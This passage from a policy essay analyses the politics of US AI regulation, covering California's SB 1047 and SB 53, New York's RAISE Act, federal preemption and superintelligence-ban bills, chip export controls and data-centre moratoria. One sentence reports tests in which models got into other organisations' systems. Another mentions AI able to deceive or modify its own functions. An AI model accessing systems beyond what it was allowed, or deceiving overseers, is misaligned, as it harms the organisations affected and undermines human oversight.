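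Start-ups had their own reason to oppose the bill, because they could have borne part of the cost of rules that applied to Meta. Many built products by adapting open models such as Meta's Llama. A start-up that spent $200,000 adapting Llama would have been at one-fiftieth of the bill's threshold for modified models, so it would have had no duties under the bill. But Meta could have been sued over what someone else did with an adapted copy. If Meta had responded by keeping its next model private, the start-up would have lost a free input that might have cost more than $100 million to replace.

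It is hard to say how likely this was. The bill required only reasonable care, and Meta also releases open models for commercial reasons that the bill would not have changed. Some start-ups feared costs that the bill did not impose. The first version covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so a cheap model might have been covered within a few years. Wiener replaced this test with the $100 million condition, but much of the opposition had already formed.

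Other fears came from the campaign against the bill. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, an account sympathetic to the bill, says it was false that developers would need a "kill switch" for open models after releasing them. It traces several such points from Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had the firm as a lead investor, then to members of Congress and finally to Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Li's repeating these arguments doesn't prove that she was acting for her investor, and she had long supported open academic research. But the sequence fits Peter Schuck's objection to Wilson, that people organise around the costs they expect.

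The trade groups centred their case on small companies. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill discriminated against start-ups, because a company that built a model from scratch faced heavier duties than one that modified an existing model. Those duties would have applied to a start-up only after it spent $100 million on one model. Trumbull found the same strategy in consumer politics, where companies borrow legitimacy from a larger and more sympathetic group.

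SB 1047 therefore counts against the simplest version of Olson's theory but not the whole of it. The theory would have had a serious problem if thousands of small firms had organised without a large member or an existing association, but these firms had Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and several trade groups. The case counts more strongly against the assumption that only the few developers a rule targets will oppose it. The same alliance would probably oppose an actual cap on the size of training runs, because investors would again own shares in the developers and start-ups would again depend on their models.

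The developers did not stay united. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporters' account. The opponents could not stop the bill in either chamber, but they only needed to persuade the governor of the state where most of them were based.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, and said that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Taken literally, the first objection implies that the law should cover small developers too, which is the opposite of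 what start-ups wanted. A year later Newsom signed a bill that used the same 10^26 figure. Either he had changed his mind about thresholds, or the liability and shutdown duties had troubled him more than his message suggested.

### What remained in the laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Li and two others. The group recommended transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on that recommendation. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It imposes no shutdown duty, audits or new liability for catastrophes, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP have lighter duties.

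SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had hardly mentioned this protection in their long letters to legislators that year. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Trade groups still opposed the bill, but without the broad alliance of the year before, because a duty to publish documents poses little threat to people who use open models.

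New York scaled back its rules in a similar way, but within a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Industry groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite it. The version she agreed to in December dropped the prohibition, lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, and followed California's law in most of its text. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee the law.

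Illinois has since joined the two states with SB 315, another frontier safety law that does not cap the size of training runs. Wherever there is an earlier draft to compare, the final law dropped the duties that could have stopped a model and kept the duties to describe one. Developers did not prevent regulation, but the final laws burden them far less than the first drafts would have. This resembles Peltzman's compromise more than a victory for either side.

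### The federal bargain

Industry's larger aim has been to replace the state laws with a single federal law, or with none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass such a ban, as part of a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The moratorium was close to pure client politics, so under Stigler's theory it should have passed easily. But the losers included state governments, which have attorneys general, staff and allies in the Senate, so the many people who would bear the costs had organised defenders from the start.

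The next attempt to block state AI laws offered audits of large developers in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as an AI-assisted weapon or a cyberattack.

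The loudest objections concerned the benefit to developers and came from people who wanted more regulation. In a statement carried by MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, welcomed serious federal rules but refused to "tie the hands of states". The audits drew less opposition. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

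Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills so that no single bill would need approval from eight committees. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules: published risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and also depend on what a system can do, according to Saxena. The bill therefore relies less on a FLOP figure than the state laws do. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December on a combined bill.

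S. 2938, a stricter Senate bill from 2025, has made less progress. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill offers developers no protection from state law in exchange.

### A bill that would stop training

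The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only measure in the table that would forbid training runs because of their size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in late September 2026. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not yet public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

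The pause would in effect cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a level that at least twelve developers had passed by 2025. It would also forbid even minor changes to any system above that level, whereas a cap alone would let developers keep improving their existing models with small runs.

After the pause, a licensing system would require developers to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal would permanently ban both superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields or could overpower humanity, and systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. The most serious violations could bring 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar propose dissolving offending companies.

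The pause has no fixed end date, so developers would have an unusual interest in the growth of their own regulator. Companies normally gain when Congress underfunds an agency, but here the pause would never end if the department went unfunded. Developers would have to lobby for its budget and for quick confirmation of its leaders, while anyone who wanted a permanent halt could achieve one by delaying both. The head of the department would also adjust the 10^25 figure every year, and each adjustment would be worth billions of dollars to companies whose training runs are near that size.

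The bill meets some of Wilson's conditions for entrepreneurial politics. Sanders is a well-known champion, and he had a series of scandals to point to. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems during tests. But the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that it remained in committee. Trump opposed sweeping oversight, and the earlier lobbying studies suggest that his position mattered more than the industry's money. The bill also did not unite the groups that want stronger regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for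 Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Developers who ask for limits

Some of the people who would pay for a limit have asked for one. AI company employees did so in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

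Olson's theory allows for this. He observed that workers who rarely attended union meetings would still vote by large majorities to make membership compulsory. Each wanted a strong union but would not bear the burden while others avoided it. A developer can be in the same position. By the earlier estimate, the five largest developers spend less than $44 billion a year on final training runs, or under $9 billion each on average. If all five halved this spending, they would save up to $4.4 billion each on average, and none would fall behind the others. A company that cut alone would save the same amount but might lose its customers. It can therefore argue for a common limit without hypocrisy while training as fast as it can.

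Employees give the strongest evidence of sincerity. Several endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill by name, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that the present course would most likely end in catastrophe. The bill would stop much of their employers' work and reduce the value of any shares they hold, so they probably didn't endorse it to protect the business. But a few signatures out of many thousands of staff are weak evidence about the companies, and Scholz said he was not speaking for Google DeepMind.

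The companies' own conduct is harder to interpret. Sanders' office complained that developers had promised to pause if safety required it but had taken no meaningful steps. That was an overstatement, since OpenAI had announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. But the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI made without waiting for rivals required fairly little sacrifice, and the greater sacrifice, slower progress, depended on everyone else. Casar said that some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A sincere developer that feared Chinese competition would take this position, but so would one that expected no such agreement and wanted credit for asking for one.

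Critics think the companies want protection from competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening the public. This is Stigler's argument, and parts of the record support it. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. When California considered a bill with real liability the next year, OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such risks belonged to the federal government. Developers have mostly endorsed duties that resemble what they already do voluntarily, and have often also backed a federal law that would remove stricter state rules.

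The design of these laws counts against the accusation of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would ask for rules that weighed most on small firms. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's own proposed bill all place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue or very large research budgets, so they burden Anthropic and spare a start-up that might challenge it. Capture would be a more plausible explanation for a strict cap on training runs that left existing models on sale, because the cap would protect the leading developer from rivals' larger models. A good test would be whether developers supported a cap that also applied to the models they already sell. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public commitments don't include support for such a cap.

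### When a fixed threshold reaches more firms

The fixed FLOP thresholds in all these laws reach smaller companies every year, because a dollar keeps buying more computing power. By MIRI's estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP cost around $1 million in 2025, which implies roughly $100 million for 10^26. If the price falls by 30% a year, the 10^26 run will cost about $17 million after five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is consistent with this trend.

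The newcomers would change the politics because compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If meeting a law's requirements costs $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. The smaller companies would also be more numerous, more widely spread across the country and easier to sympathise with. A cap on run size would give them even more reason to organise, because each would suddenly have to stop training larger models.

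American banks have already fought over a size threshold. After the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks led the campaign to raise that threshold, arguing that they were bearing the costs of rules designed for Wall Street giants while posing much less danger. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, with 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voting with the Republicans. The largest banks stayed under the strict rules, and the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

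Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold, was one of the banks that gained. It grew to about $210 billion in assets and failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also found that the looser approach after 2018 had contributed to the failure.

The comparison with compute is imperfect, because the number of banks above $50 billion did not grow much between 2010 and 2018. Congress set the line low enough to include a few dozen very different companies, and those closest to it fought to be exempted. A FLOP threshold set near the frontier covers a more uniform group at first, but within a few years it also covers smaller developers comparable to the regional banks. If AI follows the same course, Congress would raise the threshold and keep the largest developers covered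 rather than repeal the law.

Legislators have tried to prevent this in two ways. One is to add a dollar test. SB 1047 covered only models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, so under the same 30% price fall its effective threshold would have risen to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP after five years without any vote. The revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly spare small companies that become able to afford a large run. The other is to revise the threshold regularly. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates to the legislature every year from 2027.

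Regular revision works only if officials know what they want to hold constant. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years to keep covering only the leading developers. It would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 over the same period to keep covering models of the same capability, at the rate of software progress that Scher and colleagues cite. The higher threshold, about 1,700 times the lower one, is the one that keeps the group of payers small.

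## Export rules that limit computers and chips

The FLOP thresholds in AI laws apply to what a developer does with its hardware. The United States has limited which hardware foreign buyers can get for much longer. Its export controls require companies to obtain a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, and have covered fast computers since the Cold War and AI chips since 2022. These controls are the closest any government has come to putting a chip stock limit into practice, although they restrict where the hardware goes and not how much of it exists.

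### How the limit on computers rose

Regulators in the 1990s rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating took little account of memory or how quickly processors exchanged data, so it was a rough guide to what a machine could do. The table shows how the limit changed, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

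| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Any machine classed as a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Any machine classed as a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
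| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

Businesses wanted higher limits from the start. President Bill Clinton first relaxed the limits after weeks of highly organised lobbying, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Allies such as Japan could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran could buy almost none. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where military buyers faced a stricter limit of 2,000 MTOPS.

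Russia then reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons site, and a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997. Congress tightened the rules that year through the annual defence bill, over the computer industry's objections. In CCIA's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), the head of a trade association called it futile to control technology that was already widely available.

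The new law made exporters notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

### Faster machines and organised sellers

Computer companies pressed for higher limits through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), whose co-chairmen included the head of IBM. In March 1999 the coalition warned that an ordinary personal computer would pass 2,000 MTOPS within a year (CCRE, 1999). By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Some increase was unavoidable even without lobbying, because a limit of 2,000 would have required exporters to notify the government about almost every office computer they sold to China.

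But the limit rose much faster than desktop speeds. It went up about fifteenfold, from 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 to 190,000 in January 2002, while desktops became only three to six times faster between 2000 and 2004. The 1999 limit was about six times the speed of an ordinary computer in 2000, and the 2002 limit was at least 16 times the speed of a new desktop in 2004.

The last increase began with a letter from the coalition in August 2001. The president's report to Congress justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together reached about 190,000 MTOPS. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, contacted all ten. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making such a server. A Unisys lobbyist was the coalition's other co-chairman. Several of the other companies had no plans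 to make one because they saw too little software or demand for it.

Commerce officials told the auditors that they had not studied whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, because industry had already made its case informally. Senior officials also said they lacked the resources for such studies. The law also required the president to assess military uses and the effect on national security, and the auditors found that the report assessed neither adequately. As Wilson would have expected, the regulated firms supplied most of the evidence for relaxing the rule.

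The Commerce Department disputed that the letter alone had prompted the change. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, wanted to end controls on computers. The State Department argued that buyers could link many small, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that did most of the work of a controlled computer. GAO itself had concluded in 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective, though it added that home-made clusters were slower and harder to run. Defence officials disagreed among themselves about how much this mattered.

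Both explanations are partly right. Faster machines made the limits of the mid-1990s unworkable, but they do not explain why the government adopted a limit of 190,000 MTOPS before the machines that supposedly required it were on sale. The industry won that increase even though it had little immediate money at stake. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15. American makers had also reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in third-tier countries, according to GAO's 1998 summary *Export Controls*. The makers were probably more concerned about future sales, since industry representatives described China as the important long-term market.

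The law lasted much longer than any of its limits. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. President Barack Obama was still following its procedure when he raised the limit, by then measured in a different unit, to 3.0 weighted teraflops. He informed Congress of the change in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls*.

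### A chip quota for about 120 countries

The Biden administration came closer to a true quota in its last week, in January 2025, when it published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted favoured buyers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies faced no cap, adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none, and about 120 other countries could buy a limited number.

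The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the same quota would cover about 22,000 of them.

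OpenAI added about 27 times as much computing power in 2025 as this quota allowed a country over three years. But there were ways to exceed the quota. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards it, and a country that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its share. A company that passed a security review could get a separate allowance, which would reach about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027.

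Large American cloud companies could also apply for a general authorisation, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could then have 70,000 in India without using India's quota. These arrangements favoured the American companies over local cloud companies, which did not have such large fleets on which to base a percentage.

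Nvidia nevertheless called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, which was building data centres in many countries, warned that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft asked the new Trump administration to remove the quantity limits on friendly countries. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the European Union's single market, since only ten of the 27 members were among the 18 exempt allies. Poland and Switzerland, both in the middle tier, also protested.

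Some of the AI industry objected to the rule, but Anthropic supported it and proposed making parts of it stricter. The company buys a great deal of computing power but sells no chips, so limits on foreign buyers could leave more for it to buy. Anthropic also gave security arguments for the rule that it had made before.

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before they had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced that the government was withdrawing it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). President Donald Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day,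 on a tour that included large chip deals. Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year, ten times the basic quota for a middle-tier country over three years.

It is hard to say how much the companies contributed to this result, because a new administration was already reversing its predecessor's AI policies and could cancel an agency rule without asking Congress. Nobody had yet made the kind of investment that Patashnik thinks protects reforms. The rule also imposed costs on both American companies and foreign governments, which could help each other. Nvidia and Oracle could lobby in Washington, and the governments, though they had no votes in American elections, could offer Trump investments and diplomatic agreements.

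### How Nvidia won in 2025

Controls on China have more support in Congress than limits on friendly countries. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's, which is close to a stock limit. The fight that followed was about narrower rules, mostly over the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for decades, so members try to attach measures that might never get a separate vote. The House and Senate write their own versions, and their leaders then negotiate a final text, often while the White House lobbies for changes.

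The GAIN AI Act, written by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but the final text in December left it out after White House opposition, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The figure is an opponent's estimate, but Nvidia did campaign publicly against the bill.

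Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed and which would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers during a shortage. The bill offered well-organised companies something close to the benefit that Oye and Maxwell recommend, but it still failed. The president's support for Nvidia probably mattered more than the company's money.

That December the administration also agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with about the same speed as the H100 but more memory. The government would take 25% of the revenue. Rules issued in January required an outside review of the chips and tied the quantity sold to China to sales in the United States.

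By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If each chip counts as roughly one H100, that is almost 18 times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a friendly country such as Poland. At 2025 H100 prices, the chips would have been worth about $27 billion, or roughly three weeks of Nvidia's current revenue. However, none of them had been shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China.

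### Three bills and a scandal

Supporters of tighter controls returned in 2026 with three bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would pay most directly |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of the most advanced chips to China and let Congress review other licences | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese buyers |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips or check where they are | Chipmakers and foreign data centres |
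| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | ASML, Tokyo Electron and Chinese chipmakers |

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who wrote the OVERWATCH Act, based its review process on the one for foreign arms sales. In January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed criticism that the bill would take power away from the president, and Mast dismissed another critic's argument as Nvidia's talking points. Even so, the bill's Senate version was part of the defence bill by July. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have Congress remove those provisions, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia had succeeded with the same approach a year earlier.

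Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, of helping restricted chips reach China.

Within days of Huang's admission, Banks and Warren cited the scandal in a joint call to pass the OVERWATCH Act, and sponsors of the other two bills made similar appeals, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But former Republican congressman Tiahrt still wanted the chip provisions removed to protect the industry, as he wrote in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

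According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged in closed testimony on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the final defence package with few changes, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the negotiations. The leaders had not released the final text, and the package still had to pass Congress and go to the president.

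The most important details, including the ban's length, were also unsettled. Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban in a revised version of the bill. Like New START, a temporary ban would have the weakness of an expiry date.

### What changed between the two defence bills

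In both years a chip measure got into the Senate's defence bill before the final negotiations. The scandal broke months after the 2026 provisions entered the Senate bill, so it cannot explain how they got there, but it may explain why they survived the negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed. After Huang's admission, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This fits Wilson's account of how scandals help policy entrepreneurs.

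But Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, five days after the story broke. Hakeem Jeffries, who expected to become Speaker in January, supported the restrictions, so Republicans could expect tougher bills if they waited. That gave them a reason to settle the terms while they still controlled the negotiations, and they might have done so even without the scandal.

The White House had also changed its position. It had opposed the GAIN AI Act, but in 2026 it added provisions to the OVERWATCH Act to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through foreign data centres. It also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, though it had not endorsed either bill. On 16 November the administration issued its own rule on remote access, which Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes as aimed at the training of China's best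 AI models. The scandal may have caused part of this change, although Trump defended Huang throughout.

National security cannot explain the difference by itself, because supporters of the GAIN AI Act also argued that American chips would strengthen the Chinese military. Security concerns probably help explain why both parties backed chip restrictions in each year, and why members could attach them to a defence bill. A general limit on chip production would be harder to justify including in that bill, because it would also restrict American users.

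The benefit to American buyers does not explain the result either, because the bill that offered it most directly was the one that failed. The 2026 bills might also leave more chips for American companies, but they do not give those companies a right to buy first.

The cost of the new rules to Nvidia is a better explanation than it might seem. Nvidia's long-term interest in the Chinese market had not shrunk, but the immediate cost was low. Nvidia had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, and its sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of the total. Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the OVERWATCH Act would mostly prevent a future president from allowing sales that Nvidia already could not make.

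Nvidia's response to the Chip Security Act supports the same conclusion. An industry group that Nvidia belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can show where its processors are. A company has less to lose from a law requiring chip tracking if it has already built and installed a tracking system.

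Several possible causes changed within a few weeks, so we cannot separate their effects by looking at one bill. The computer controls of 1997 suggest what to watch for next. Then too, reports of diverted machines led Congress to tighten export rules through the defence bill. That law let the president raise the limit after notifying Congress, and less than two years later Clinton announced the first of five increases. The OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power to block licences, so the controls would erode more slowly if members kept paying attention, but the Commerce Department would still run the licensing system.

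### Who pays when the chips go elsewhere

An export ban costs a chipmaker much less than a production limit of the same size. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and would sell ten of them to China. If the government bans those sales while other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell the ten chips to them for almost the same price. If a production limit stops Nvidia from making those ten chips, it loses the sales and can recover the money only through higher prices. Nvidia's defeats over exports are therefore weak evidence that Congress could limit its total output.

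The two rules would also produce different alliances. Amazon and Microsoft had reason to support the GAIN AI Act because it would have given them more chips, but a production limit would leave them with fewer. Politicians who want the United States to stay ahead of China could easily change sides if a production limit bound only American companies.

Many of those hurt by export rules are foreign and cannot vote in the United States, so in Peltzman's formula they do not add to the number of voters who oppose the politician. They include Chinese technology companies and the Polish start-ups that would have competed for chips under the Diffusion Rule. A domestic chip quota would also hurt American businesses, universities and users. Export controls should therefore be easier to pass than a general stock limit, even if both withheld the same number of chips.

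Foreign companies that bear the costs of export rules can still have influence if they control something Washington needs. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, compared with Nvidia's 2%, and it is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. The one concession equipment makers obtained in the final negotiations would let them service restricted machines already in China with American permission. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so.

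## Data centre restrictions: bills, ballots and opinion polls

Unlike export controls, which limit who can buy American chips, a freeze on data centres limits where owners can run them. Chips need a building, power and cooling, so a place that stops building data centres soon stops adding chips. Congress has not passed a national freeze, but in 2026 dozens of American towns and a few states adopted their own limits.

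### What the federal moratorium would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. The bill aims to pause AI development for the safety of humanity, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A run cap would offer the same diffuse benefit.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill, defines an AI data centre as a site that meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second is that it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks that can each take at least 20 kilowatts. AI hardware usually needs such cooling or racks, while a data centre that stores company records often doesn't. Connected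 sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt limit by dividing a campus into smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20 megawatts can power about 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. New sites below the power limit could therefore train very large models unless a regulator stopped them under the vaguer "at scale" test.

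The bill would halt upgrades as well as construction, including projects already under way. A ban on construction alone would let owners replace old chips with faster ones, which the bill would partly prevent. It doesn't define an upgrade, but it treats server racks as part of the data centre, so a regulator could count installing a new generation of racks as an upgrade. If even like-for-like replacement counted, the American chip stock would shrink as chips wore out.

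The freeze has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give affected communities the power to reject them, forbid subsidies for them and guarantee union jobs. One of the laws would have to state explicitly that it ends the freeze. These conditions give unions, environmentalists and local campaigners reasons to support the bill, but they also add opponents. A later Congress could still repeal the act by an ordinary vote without meeting any of the conditions.

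The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. This answers the objection that developers would simply build abroad, but it also imposes costs on chipmakers. A simple building freeze has the political advantage of sparing them. The bill would give that up, because it could stop many of Nvidia's sales of replacement chips at home and new chips overseas.

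### The two federal bills in Congress

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. It had nine original co-sponsors, according to the official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and 14 by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A hostile opinion column, Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), reported 20 in early November. The column also reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop training above a FLOP threshold, had nine original co-sponsors in late September and 12 in November. All of them are Democrats.

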